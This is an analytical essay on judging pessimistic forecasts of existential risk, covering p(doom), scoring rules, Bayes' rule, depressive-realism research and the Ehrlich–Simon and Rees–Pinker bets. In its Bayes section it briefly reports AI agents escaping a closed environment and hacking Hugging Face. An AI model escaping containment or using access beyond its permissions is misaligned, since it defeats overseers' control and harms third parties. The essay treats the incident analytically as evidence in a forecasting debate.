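# Pessimistic Forecasts of Existential Risk: Realism or Fallacy?

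## What it means to call a grim forecast realistic or fallacious

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other loss from which humanity's prospects never recover. Scientists and other writers have warned of such risks from nuclear war, engineered disease and, in recent years, artificial intelligence (AI). A warning becomes a pessimistic forecast when its author gives the bad outcome a high probability. Critics often reply that the author has reasoned badly, perhaps by mistaking a vivid story for a likely one or a gloomy mood for a finding. Sometimes they are right, but sometimes the evidence supports the high probability. It is hard to tell which is the case, partly because people who know the subject well disagree so widely.

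Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, for example, disagree about how dangerous AI is, and ignorance of the technology cannot explain the gap. With Yoshua Bengio, they shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Hinton put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20% in August 2026. LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). In April 2024 he had put the chance below 0.01%, less than that of an asteroid doing it. The bottom of Hinton's range is a thousand times the top of LeCun's.

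### What p(doom) is a probability of

People in AI use p(doom), short for "probability of doom", to mean a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The term was in use by 2009 and became widely known in 2023. People often give the number without a date or a definition. Scribner notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

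*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), distinguishes existential catastrophes from other catastrophes by whether humanity could recover. A catastrophe that isn't existential affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but still allows people to rebuild, as Europe did after the Black Death. Forecasting studies use a similar threshold for what they call a global catastrophe, in which more than 10% of living people die within five years. Because the chapter's definition of existential depends on recovery, a war that killed half of humanity might not qualify, while a tyranny that nobody could ever remove might qualify even if it killed few people.

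Forecasts can differ widely depending on how the risk is defined. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, who later led research at the US AI Safety Institute, gave roughly 20% to an AI takeover and roughly 50% to humanity irreversibly spoiling its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Either figure could be called his p(doom). The time period matters even more. A steady risk of 10% per decade adds up to about 65% over a century, since the chance of getting through all ten decades is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A risk of 10% per century is about 1% per decade. Two people who both answer "10%" may therefore disagree tenfold about the risk, and an apparent tenfold disagreement may come only from using different time periods. Definitions can't explain the whole gap between Hinton and LeCun, but they are the easiest thing to check before accusing anyone of a fallacy.

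### Three things people call pessimism

The word pessimism can refer to a temperament, a probability estimate or a way of making decisions. A pessimist by temperament expects things to go badly, in small matters as well as large ones. Experiments can test whether this temperament distorts a person's judgement, but the temperament itself is neither true nor false.

A pessimistic forecast assigns a high probability to a bad outcome, and even a cheerful person can make one. Pessimism can be correct or incorrect only when it takes the form of a forecast, because a forecast is a claim about the world.

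People can also give bad outcomes extra weight when deciding what to do, without thinking them likely. Hinton argued in a *Guardian* interview that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, according to 字母榜's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. Someone who refuses to get in still believes that the car will probably be fine. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, make a similar point about military planners, who prepare for an attack on the scale of September 11th even if they judge it improbable. They add that two decision-makers who accept identical forecasts may still choose differently, because they differ in what they value, what they can do and how much risk they will bear. Large stakes also strengthen the case for precaution. Gowers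 (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, points out that cutting the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Whether such precaution is a good rule is a separate question from whether the forecast behind it is accurate.

Speakers often switch between talking about the probability and talking about the decision. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, complained that Hinton's number had no basis in science, Hinton replied, in 字母榜's account, that he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen. *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that a month earlier he had told the BBC that 10% seemed a reasonable figure, that 1% would be silly, and that nobody knew how to make the estimate. These remarks are hard to reconcile.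 Ruling out 1% is a claim about the probability, whatever else he wants to convey, so it is fair to ask him for the grounds.

### Wrong forecasts and bad reasoning

Suppose a surgeon tells a patient that an operation carries a 10% risk of death, and the patient lives. This does not show the surgeon was wrong, because nine in ten patients should live if the figure is right. Likewise, a 10% forecast of catastrophe by the end of 2030 is not refuted if no catastrophe occurs. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, though it should count heavily against a 95% forecast if the predicted event does not happen.

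The reverse error is to credit a forecaster for a prediction that came true by luck. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes Roger Babson, an early twentieth-century economic forecaster who thought Newton's physics could predict the economy. His method did not work especially well, but he succeeded by advertising the forecasts that had come true.

Bad arguments can also lead to true conclusions. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician, describes how in January 2025 he argued against extinction risk in a recorded conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI. His main point was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now classes his arguments as "layer-1", meaning the objections that come to mind first, to which people who have studied the subject have long had answers. The failure of those arguments left his low estimate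 without support, but it did not show that the risk was high. Logicians call it the argument from fallacy when someone infers that a conclusion is false because somebody argued for it badly. People can make this mistake about both pessimistic and optimistic forecasts.

Motive is an even weaker guide to whether a forecast is realistic. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, suspects that somebody profits whenever AI insiders talk of extinction, and LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety have an agenda. Gowers, by contrast, admits that he had avoided reading about the risk because he feared the moral responsibilities that would follow if he came to believe in it. All three observations may be accurate, and they are reasons to look harder at the evidence, but they don't change the probability that AI will kill anyone.

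### Tools for judging a forecast

A forecast can be judged only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would count against it. Harford gives the example of a claim that Ruritania "may soon be facing a currency crisis", which fails this test because "soon" and "crisis" are undefined. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades scoring experts, requires an objective measure and a deadline. The forecast "The Ruritanian crown will lose a quarter of its value against the dollar by 31 December" meets both requirements. Testing a forecast stated as a probability usually requires many cases.

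With many cases, one can check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If it rains on about 30 of the 100 days for which a forecaster said 30%, those forecasts are well calibrated. The check must cover the forecaster's whole record, which Babson's advertising left out. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a person who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be rainy.

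The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, reflects both qualities. For each question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 90% scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

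Most good forecasts start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. If 3 of a firm's last 30 projects finished on time, 10% is a sensible first guess for the chance that the next one will. But the forecaster has to choose which past cases to count, known as the reference class, and could as easily have picked all projects in the industry or only those with the same manager. For AI, this choice nearly determines the answer. Someone who classes AI as a new technology will start with a very low estimate of the risk, because new technologies have never wiped out humanity, while someone who classes it as the arrival of a more capable species will start much higher, because such arrivals have often gone badly for the species already there.

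An event can have a probability above zero even if it has never happened. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of an event that has happened *k* times in *n* trials as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This gives about 2% after 50 trials without the event and about 0.1% after 1,000, so the estimate depends heavily on what one counts as a trial.

Shendruk argues that a p(doom) is only a hunch expressed as a percentage, because extinction by AI has no baseline. Air-crash odds, by contrast, draw on more than a century of aviation records, and rain forecasts draw on physics and long series of measurements. She is right that a p(doom) isn't based on an observed frequency, but that leaves a low number as unsupported as a high one. Forecasts can also rest on other kinds of evidence. Before July 1945 nobody had set off a nuclear weapon, yet physicists had good grounds, from theory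 and smaller experiments, for thinking that one would explode. A forecaster who lacks past cases has to support the forecast with an argument, and readers then need to examine that argument.

Bayes' rule fixes how far new evidence should move a probability. It is simplest in odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, the chance that a thing is so against the chance that it is not. The rule is then:

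new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that a dam has a hidden crack, which is odds of 1 to 99. An instrument then shows a reading that is ten times as common in cracked dams as in sound ones. That likelihood ratio of ten raises the odds to 10 to 99, or a probability of about 9%. The engineer should worry much more than before but still think the dam is probably sound.

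In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped the closed environment meant to hold them and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 字母榜, Hinton sees science fiction coming true. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did what people had asked of them and that the containment was "leaky and horribly designed". The two men disagree about the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable such an incident is if AI will threaten humanity than if it won't. If badly built containment leaks either way, the ratio is close to 1 and the incident should hardly change anyone's forecast. But if both men accepted a ratio of ten, Hinton would go from 10% to about 53%, and LeCun from 0.01% to 0.1%. They would remain as far apart in odds as they began, so a persistent disagreement does not by itself show that either side is ignoring the evidence.

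### Why rare events are hard to score

Scoring forecasts should eventually settle such disagreements, but only very slowly when the events are rare. Suppose forecasters consider 100 possible events, exactly one of which happens, and each forecaster gives the same probability for every event.

| Answer to every question | Brier score when the event does not happen | Brier score when it happens | Average over 100 questions |
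|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.0100 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0099 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.0180 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2500 |
| 99% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.9703 |

The person who says 1% has the frequency exactly right and scores 0.0099. The person who says 10% has overestimated tenfold and scores 0.018. The difference of 0.0081 is tiny on a scale that runs to 1. In general, if the true frequency is *p* and the forecaster always says *f*, the average score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². No forecaster can avoid the first term. The second term depends on the error in percentage points, so this tenfold overestimate adds less to the score than giving a fair coin a 60% chance of heads. An optimist who says 1% when the truth is 10% also adds 0.0081. Someone who says 0% when the truth is 1% scores only 0.0001 worse than the best possible forecast. The logarithmic score, which depends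 on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, is harsher here. It gives an infinite penalty if the event happens even once after a forecast of 0%.

Suppose one forecaster gives a feared event a 1% chance and another gives it 10%. By Bayes' rule, each time such an event fails to happen, the odds in favor of the first forecaster rise by a factor of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. It takes 25 independent non-events in a row to shift the odds by a factor of ten.

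Extinction offers no such series, because nobody would be left to score the forecast if it came. Every extinction forecast that anybody scores will therefore have an outcome of 0. Shendruk observes that religions have been predicting the end of the world for thousands of years and have been wrong every time. Those failures refute the prophets who named a date with certainty, but any list of past extinction forecasts that living people draw up can contain only failures, however dangerous the past was. For the same reason, whoever said 0% would always win a contest scored on extinction questions alone. Harford calls Tetlock's advice to set a deadline and wait "not wholly satisfactory" in this case. Even on the question of when AI will match human workers, Sarma and colleagues find that the field lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate against. Forecasters can be scored on smaller losses that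 leave survivors, such as a thousand deaths or a billion pounds, which helps if people who judge small disasters well also judge extinction well.

Reassuring forecasts must meet the same tests. "Zero concerns" gives neither a date nor a probability, and it is less falsifiable than Hinton's 10% to 20%. The investor Marc Andreessen gave a p(doom) of 0% in 2024. If he meant it, no evidence could change his mind, because zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, according to Scribner, and would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10,000 against doom to reach even odds. Both men should explain how they became so sure.

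## Experiments on whether pessimists judge more accurately

The idea that gloomy people see the world as it is comes from experimental psychology. In 1979 the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published four experiments in which they found depressed students to be "sadder but wiser". Psychologists now call this depressive realism. If it holds generally, a gloomy person's grim forecast might deserve more trust, because everyone else's judgement would be distorted.

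### The button and the light

Alloy and Abramson wanted to test helplessness theory, which predicts that depressed people underestimate their influence over what happens to them. They sorted student volunteers into depressed and non-depressed groups by self-reported symptoms (*Sadder but wiser?*, Jordan News, 2022). Each student had a button and a green light. On every trial, the student pressed the button or didn't, and the light then came on or stayed off. Afterwards, the student estimated how much control the button gave over the light.

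The experimenters knew the right answer because they had set it themselves. Venkatesh, Moulds and Mitchell (2018), in *Testing for Depressive Realism in a Clinically Depressed Sample*, give the usual measure of control:

ΔP = P(light, given a press) − P(light, given no press)

Suppose the light comes on in 75% of trials whether or not the student presses the button. A student who presses on 20 trials out of 40 will see about 15 lights after a press and 15 without one. ΔP is then 15/20 − 15/20, or zero, so the student has no control. A student who presses on 36 trials can easily miss this, because about 27 lights follow a press and there are only four other trials to compare them with.

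Non-depressed students tended to think they controlled a light that they could not influence, especially if it came on often or they wanted it to. Psychologists call this the illusion of control. Depressed students gave estimates close to their actual level of control in all four experiments. This surprised Alloy and Abramson, who had expected them to underestimate their control, based on helplessness theory.

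A later study of psychiatric patients, *Depressive realism and clinical depression* (2010), found that those with major depression were less likely than other people to overestimate their control when they had none, but underestimated it when they had some. This suggests that they were more accurate in the first case because they gave lower answers throughout, rather than because they judged their control better.

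### Larger samples and a replication

Moore and Fresco (2012), in *Depressive realism*, pooled 75 studies with 7,305 participants from five countries. They found a tiny difference in the direction that Alloy and Abramson had reported, with a Cohen's d of −0.07. Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small. A gap of 0.07 means that a randomly chosen depressed person would make a less rosy judgement than a randomly chosen non-depressed person about 52% of the time, assuming bell-shaped distributions. Both groups were too positive on average, by 0.14 for the depressed and 0.29 for the others.

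The effect was also smaller in the better tests, those with an objective standard of truth (−0.03), than in studies without one (−0.15). Without such a standard, researchers can show that depressed people are gloomier than others, but not that they are right. Venkatesh and colleagues note that, for judgements of control, Moore and Fresco found a strong illusion in both groups (0.53 and 0.60).

Venkatesh and colleagues then tested depressive realism under conditions meant to favor it. They recruited 28 people with clinical depression and 39 without, and had some of them dwell on their moods beforehand, because one theory held that such brooding causes the effect. The light came on in 30 of 40 trials, whatever participants pressed. Participants believed they had some control whether or not they were depressed or had brooded, and the groups did not differ. With only 28 depressed participants,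 though, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference.

Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, ran a larger test, with 246 online workers and 134 students. They preregistered it, recording their plan before collecting the data so that they could not pick a convenient analysis afterwards. Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic* describes three versions of the task. In two, participants had no control over the light, which came on in a quarter of the rounds in one version and three-quarters in the other. In the third they had some control. Among the online workers, people with more depressive symptoms overestimated their control, the opposite of the 1979 result, though the researchers suspect that anxiety may explain this. Among the students, symptoms made little difference. Participants also guessed their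 own scores on an intelligence test, and depressed participants were no less overconfident than the rest.

Alloy told Jordan News that the study by Dev and colleagues was not a direct replication. They had repeated only the second of the four original experiments, which had the least robust findings. They had measured depression in advance, so moods could have changed by the day of the test, and they had asked about control throughout the task instead of only at the end. She also pointed out that their non-depressed participants showed no illusion of control. This is a problem for the replication, because an experiment cannot show that depressed people avoid an error if the comparison group does not make it either. But Alloy also rejects the popular version of her own finding. She said that realism appears only under certain conditions, and that it "simply isn't true" that depressed people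 perceive the world more accurately in general.

*Depression and accuracy of judgment* (Yeung, Lam and Chan, 2026) has since pooled 130 articles covering 33,043 people. Overall, depressed people judged slightly *less* accurately (Hedges's g = 0.09, a measure similar to Cohen's d). They did better when the task concerned control, required complex analysis or was about themselves. They did worse when the task was simple or about something other than themselves, or when the depression was severe. Forecasting nuclear war requires complex analysis but is not mainly about the forecaster, so these patterns give conflicting predictions of how well depressed people would do it. Both pooled estimates are so near zero that one can infer almost nothing about a forecaster's accuracy from their mood.

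### Whether most people are too optimistic

A second argument for trusting pessimists applies whether or not they are depressed. If nearly everybody is biased towards optimism, a person who sounds gloomy may simply lack that bias. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called optimism "the most significant of the cognitive biases".

Much of the evidence builds on Weinstein's *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980). He asked 258 students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates'. On average, they rated themselves more likely than others to experience good events, such as owning a home, and less likely to experience bad ones, such as lung cancer. The students' chances could not, on average, be better than the class average, so Weinstein concluded that they were too optimistic.

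Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, a critique with the same main title, showed that people with no bias at all could produce this pattern. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, illustrate the problem with lung cancer, which about 6% of people in the UK get. Imagine 100 people who know their own futures perfectly. They answer on the usual scale, from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely). The six who will get cancer circle +3. The other 94 have a risk of zero, which is below the 6% average, and they circle −1. The group's average answer is

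(6 × 3 + 94 × (−1)) / 100 = −0.76

A researcher would read the average of −0.76 as optimism, although nobody has made a mistake. For the answers to average zero, the six would have to circle a number close to 16 to offset the others' −1, but the scale stops at 3.

Small samples make it worse, because a random group of 20 people has a 29% chance (0.94^20) of including nobody who will get the disease, and the average answer is then −1. People also tend to overestimate rare risks. If everyone believes that 10% of people get a disease that affects 6%, warning signs such as a family history will turn up less often than that belief implies. The average person will then estimate their own risk at below 10% and look optimistic, even though that estimate is still above the true 6%.

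Rare *good* events can help separate wishful thinking from the statistical artefact, because the two predict opposite results. Wishful people should exaggerate their chances of such an event, whereas the artefact arises because most people will correctly say that it is less likely to happen to them than to the average person. *Egocentrism and focalism unrealistic optimism and pessimism* reports that people were pessimistic about rare good events and common bad ones, and optimistic only about common good events and rare bad ones. The paper attributes this to people thinking about their own chances and neglecting everybody else's, but Harris and Hahn's statistical account predicts the same pattern. When Harris and colleagues controlled for the artefacts in five studies, they found no remaining optimism. In two of the studies, participants even overestimated the chance of severe outcomes relative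 to neutral ones. If people did the same with extinction, it would inflate their estimates of the risk, but the studies did not test forecasts of extinction.

Defenders of optimism bias reply that the evidence for it goes beyond Weinstein's questionnaire. *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* distinguishes four ways of measuring it and argues that the statistical criticisms mainly affect one, the comparison of a whole group with its average. Other evidence comes from a task that Tali Sharot and her colleagues developed, in which participants estimate their chance of a misfortune such as card fraud, see how often it happens to people like them, and then estimate again. In *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, 27 participants changed their estimates less after bad news than after good (d = 0.48).

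Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argue that this too is a statistical artefact. One problem is how researchers decide what counts as bad news. Suppose a non-smoker thinks that 20% of people get a certain disease and puts her own chance at 10%, then learns that the true figure is 15%. Because 15% is higher than her estimate for herself, researchers using the standard rule class this as bad news and expect her to raise that estimate. But she has learned that the disease is rarer than she thought, so she should lower it. She had put her own odds at 1 to 9 and the average person's at 1 to 4, which made hers four-ninths of the average. Four-ninths of the true odds, 15 to 85, gives a probability of about 7%. If she correctly lowers her estimate from 10% to 7%, researchers following the rule will record that she ignored a warning.

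Shah and colleagues compared participants with this Bayesian standard in five experiments and found no optimistic updating, though they conceded that every available method of analysis has serious weaknesses. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* also used a Bayesian standard but did find optimistic updating. Its simulated Bayesian reasoners changed their estimates more after bad news than after good, so correct reasoning would not have produced the human participants' reluctance to update on bad news.

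The two camps have since disagreed about neutral events, which give people nothing to be optimistic about. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, reported lopsided updating even for these events. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, gave 100 people a corrected version of the task, with events such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks, and found no such pattern (p = 0.74). They still found none after dropping the quarter of trials that the sorting rule might have misclassified. Optimistic updating may be real, but it is too contested to support the claim that pessimists see dangers everyone else misses.

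### Boomsters and doomsters

None of these experiments measures forecasting skill. Philip Tetlock measured it directly by collecting about 28,000 forecasts of world affairs from 284 political experts and checking them against events. In his talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) said that neither the optimists nor the pessimists among the experts were more accurate.

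Accuracy depended more on how the experts thought. "Hedgehogs" applied one grand theory to everything with great confidence. "Foxes" distrusted grand theories, drew on many ideas and changed their minds as events unfolded. Foxes were more accurate and better calibrated, while hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term forecasts. In *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's 2005 book of the same name, LeCompte adds that hedgehogs predicted too much change, which counts against forecasts of both imminent ruin and imminent abundance. Their failed predictions included a global depression and a Dow Jones index of 36,000. But they also had some remarkable successes, such as predicting the civil war in Yugoslavia.

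Tetlock and colleagues complain in *Long range subjective probability* that popular accounts often make the experts sound worse than they were. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. However, most of the questions concerned events only one, three or five years ahead. A few longer-range questions, first asked in 1988 and 1997, could not be fully settled until 2022.

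Audiences may not reward accuracy. In a 1983 experiment by the psychologist Teresa Amabile, people who read favourable and unfavourable book reviews rated the negative reviewers as more intelligent and expert, but less likeable. Reviewing books is different from forecasting, but if audiences judge forecasters the same way, pessimistic forecasters will seem more competent than their forecasts warrant.

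### From a group's bias to a single forecast

Even a large, well-established bias would not settle whether a particular forecast is wrong. If a surveyor has inspected 100 houses and overestimated the risk of subsidence by five percentage points on average, a buyer who knows nothing else about the next house should subtract five points from the surveyor's estimate. But if there is a crack running up the wall, the buyer should examine it rather than rely only on that correction.

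Participants in these studies judged lights, illnesses and elections, not extinction, for which there is no large set of comparable cases. Tournaments have since asked superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, about extinction, but their answers have not been scored. The experiments on mood also don't test whether people who study AI risk chose the subject because they were already worried.

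## Paul Ehrlich, Martin Rees and the bets made against them

Anyone can check a forecast that has a number and a date, which is a better test of accuracy than the forecaster's mood. Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, published such a forecast in *New Scientist* in December 1967. He predicted vast famines between 1970 and 1985 and wrote, "Hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death". The Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026), a hostile obituary, quotes the article. Ehrlich turned the article into *The Population Bomb* (1968), which brought him worldwide attention, according to Stanford's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026).

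The book predicted the famines for the 1970s and said "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate", according to *The Real Population Bomb*, a critique from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group. PaperBackSwap, a book-exchange site, quotes Ehrlich as writing that India could not possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980.

Elsewhere in *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich was more guarded. American Vision, a Christian advocacy group, reproduces a passage from the first edition in which he wrote that if the optimists were right, the misery of 1968 would last for perhaps two more decades. If the pessimists were right, massive famines would come "possibly in the early 1970's, certainly by the early 1980's". He thought most of the evidence favoured the pessimists and wanted people to plan on that assumption. That passage is partly advice about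 decisions, but his famous predictions were unconditional. He also called for population control in the United States, "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail".

### What happened to the famines

Famines often killed more than 10 million people a decade from the late 1800s until the 1960s, but the toll has since dropped to about one or two million, according to Human Progress' *Famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past*. The "hundreds of millions" of deaths Ehrlich predicted would have meant at least 200 million, a hundred times the higher figure. The world death rate also fell. Major famines in Asia, where Ehrlich expected some of the worst, ended around the middle of the twentieth century, though Our World in Data points out North Korea as a stark exception.

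The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* finds that new famines have kept breaking out over the past 150 years, so the main change is in how many people they kill. The Competitive Enterprise Institute concedes that famines have killed millions since 1968, but argues that none occurred because world food production fell behind population. By its figures, food production per head rose by 26.5% in the forty years after the book.

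That rise works out at only about 0.6% a year, which is how much faster food output grew than population. Ehrlich was right that population was growing very quickly, at about 2% a year, and if harvests had grown somewhat more slowly, there would have been less food per person every year. But he wrongly treated harvests as nearly fixed. Plant breeders had already developed short, high-yielding varieties of wheat, and farmers in India and elsewhere were starting to plant them, with more fertiliser and irrigation. The better seed and fertiliser in effect made up for land the farmers did not have. Ehrlich later admitted that he had underestimated this change, known as the green revolution.

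More food only partly explains the fall in famine deaths, so a forecast that compares only population with food supply will miss other causes. Our World in Data's *Why do far fewer people die in famines today?* warns that people often overemphasise food supply per head, and attributes the fall to several developments together, including better health. An encyclopaedia entry on the book *The Population Bomb* mentions the argument that democracies with a free press almost never suffer long famines.

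Ehrlich's reasoning also left out how soon families would choose to have fewer children. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Birth dearth' worries pale in comparison to overpopulation* reports a fall from 6 births per mother in 1972 to about 2.9 some decades later. Ehrlich attributed the fall to women's education and jobs, contraception and the cost of large families. He has also suggested that it helped prevent the famines, which would make his book partly a self-defeating forecast, a warning that leads people to prevent what it predicts. This defence is weak for the 1970s, because most of the people who needed feeding in 1975 were already alive in 1968, and fewer births could not have saved hundreds of millions of them. He had also written that the deaths would come whatever crash programmes anyone began. Ehrlich and his wife Anne later called their scenarios "way off, especially in their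 timing", but maintained that they had drawn attention to problems people should have been thinking about.

### Five metals for ten years

Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Maryland, thought Ehrlich had misunderstood how population affects resources. Collins (2011), in *The Simon-Ehrlich bet*, explains that Simon considered the human mind the ultimate resource. He thought more people would use more copper but would also find more of it and invent substitutes, and he expected the inventions to outweigh the added demand. He offered a bet on this. According to the environmental scientist Donella Meadows, his opponent could choose any raw material and any future date, and Simon would pay if the price had risen by then and collect if it had fallen.

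Ehrlich accepted Simon's bet in 1980, together with the physicists John Harte and John Holdren. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and on paper bought $200 worth of each, or $1,000 in all. The bet ran for ten years, until September 1990. If the same quantities then cost more than $1,000 after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would. World population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but the real price of all five metals fell. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07, as the basket had lost nearly 58% of its real value.

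Simon took the riskier side. Prices cannot fall below zero, so Ehrlich could lose at most $1,000, but Simon would have owed $2,000 if the basket's price had tripled. *Better lucky than good*, a later analysis, therefore treats the bet as a short sale, in which someone sells an asset he doesn't own and profits if its price falls.

Economics textbooks and newspaper columns regularly retell the result, often as proof that the world need not worry about running out of anything. In *Luck or Skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) reran the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2007, each time putting equal sums into the same five metals. Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of the 98 periods, with an average gain of 10.5%. Over 25-year periods he would have won 59%, with an average gain of 13.8%. The decade the two men chose was one of the 15 worst for Ehrlich. Kiel and colleagues published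 a version in 2010 that extends the data to 2008, and Ehrlich still comes out ahead.

Each of the 98 periods overlaps almost entirely with the next, so there are only about ten separate decades of evidence. In an earlier study that Kiel and colleagues cite, which used ten decades without overlap, Simon would have won five of them by large margins, and also the century as a whole. Who would "usually" have won therefore depends on how one divides the same history into periods.

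Simon was lucky with the timing. Giberson's *Simon V. Ehrlich, Again* quotes the investor Paul Kedrosky's point that the bet began after ten years of soaring commodity prices, when a fall was more likely than usual. The price of tin then collapsed in 1985 after an international cartel ran out of money to prop it up, which had little to do with human ingenuity. But the reanalysis doesn't vindicate Ehrlich either. A gain of 10.5% over ten years is about 1% a year, and 13.8% over 25 years is about half a percent a year. If the metals had been running out as he feared, their prices should have risen much faster.

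Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how little the bet could show. The twentieth century was not one in which these metals ran out, and Simon would still have won only about 39% of the ten-year periods. Suppose he would have won 20% of them in a world that was about to run short. The likelihood ratio of his victory is then about two, enough to turn even odds into two to one. (The 20% is a guess, but it would have to be far lower to make the bet decisive.)

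Metal prices are also a poor measure of how well people live. Kiel and colleagues list business cycles, political upheaval, cartels and speculation among the things that move them. Metals get cheaper in a recession, when people lose their jobs, and more expensive in a boom, when people find work. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, adds that prices reflect how scarce one resource is relative to others, not how scarce resources are altogether, and concludes that neither man showed skill. Ehrlich and Simon tried to arrange a second bet but could not agree on terms, because Ehrlich wanted to bet on physical trends such as temperature and carbon dioxide, whereas Simon insisted on measures of human welfare such as life expectancy. The original forecast could be tested directly by counting famine deaths. By 1985 the count had already refuted it, and an Ehrlich win in the bet would not have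 changed that.

### A million casualties by the end of 2020

The astronomer Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, made a forecast that looks much easier to settle. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, an article written with his opponent, Rees (2021) recounts that he first wrote about the hazards of biotechnology in 2002. He then offered a wager on Long Bets, a website for public predictions, that "bioterror or bioerror" would lead to one incident with a million casualties inside six months, and that those six months would begin by the end of 2020. By bioerror he meant an accident with effects like those of an attack. Under the detailed terms, casualties included both the dead and people who needed hospital treatment.

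Pinker, a Harvard psychologist known for his books on the decline of violence, took the other side of Rees's bet in 2017. The stake was $400, and the winnings would go to charity. Long Bets requires even odds, according to Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, which makes it hard to infer a probability from the bet. Someone betting purely for money should want better than a 50% chance of winning, but Rees was betting for charity and publicity, and he "fervently hoped to lose".

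Rees argued that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe, and that no regulation could restrain all of them. Pinker replied that very few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of those have the skill and discipline to engineer a superbug. He also appealed to the base rate. The worst bioterror attack he could cite, by the Rajneeshee cult in Oregon, sickened 751 people and killed nobody. An accidental release of anthrax in the Soviet Union killed 66. Rees's threshold was more than a thousand times either toll.

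The base rate is less reassuring than it looks from those numbers. Pinker himself accepted that pandemics have a "thick tail", meaning that extreme cases are unlikely but not astronomically so. A short list of past events may therefore look mild only because the worst kind has not happened yet. Rees replied that these rare events dominate the total risk. Many virologists also suspect that the influenza pandemic of 1977, which killed several hundred thousand people, began with a laboratory or a vaccine trial. If so, something close to the event Rees bet on had already happened.

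COVID-19 then caused well over a million casualties within six months. The bet's wording excluded natural pandemics, so Pinker would win if the virus had jumped from animals to people, and Rees would win if it had leaked from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Most experts favoured an animal origin when the bet was due to be settled in January 2021, but the two men immediately agreed that they could not rule out a leak, and they postponed the settlement.

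In 2022 Rees and Pinker adopted a criterion from the forecasting site Metaculus. Rees would win if at least two of 11 listed public health agencies stated before 2025 that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. The science writer Matt Ridley, who believes that the virus leaked from a laboratory, went through the list in December 2024 and found hardly any agency likely to express a view either way. One listed agency, Public Health England, no longer existed. The Metaculus (2020) question resolved to "No" in January 2025, so Pinker won on the agreed terms.

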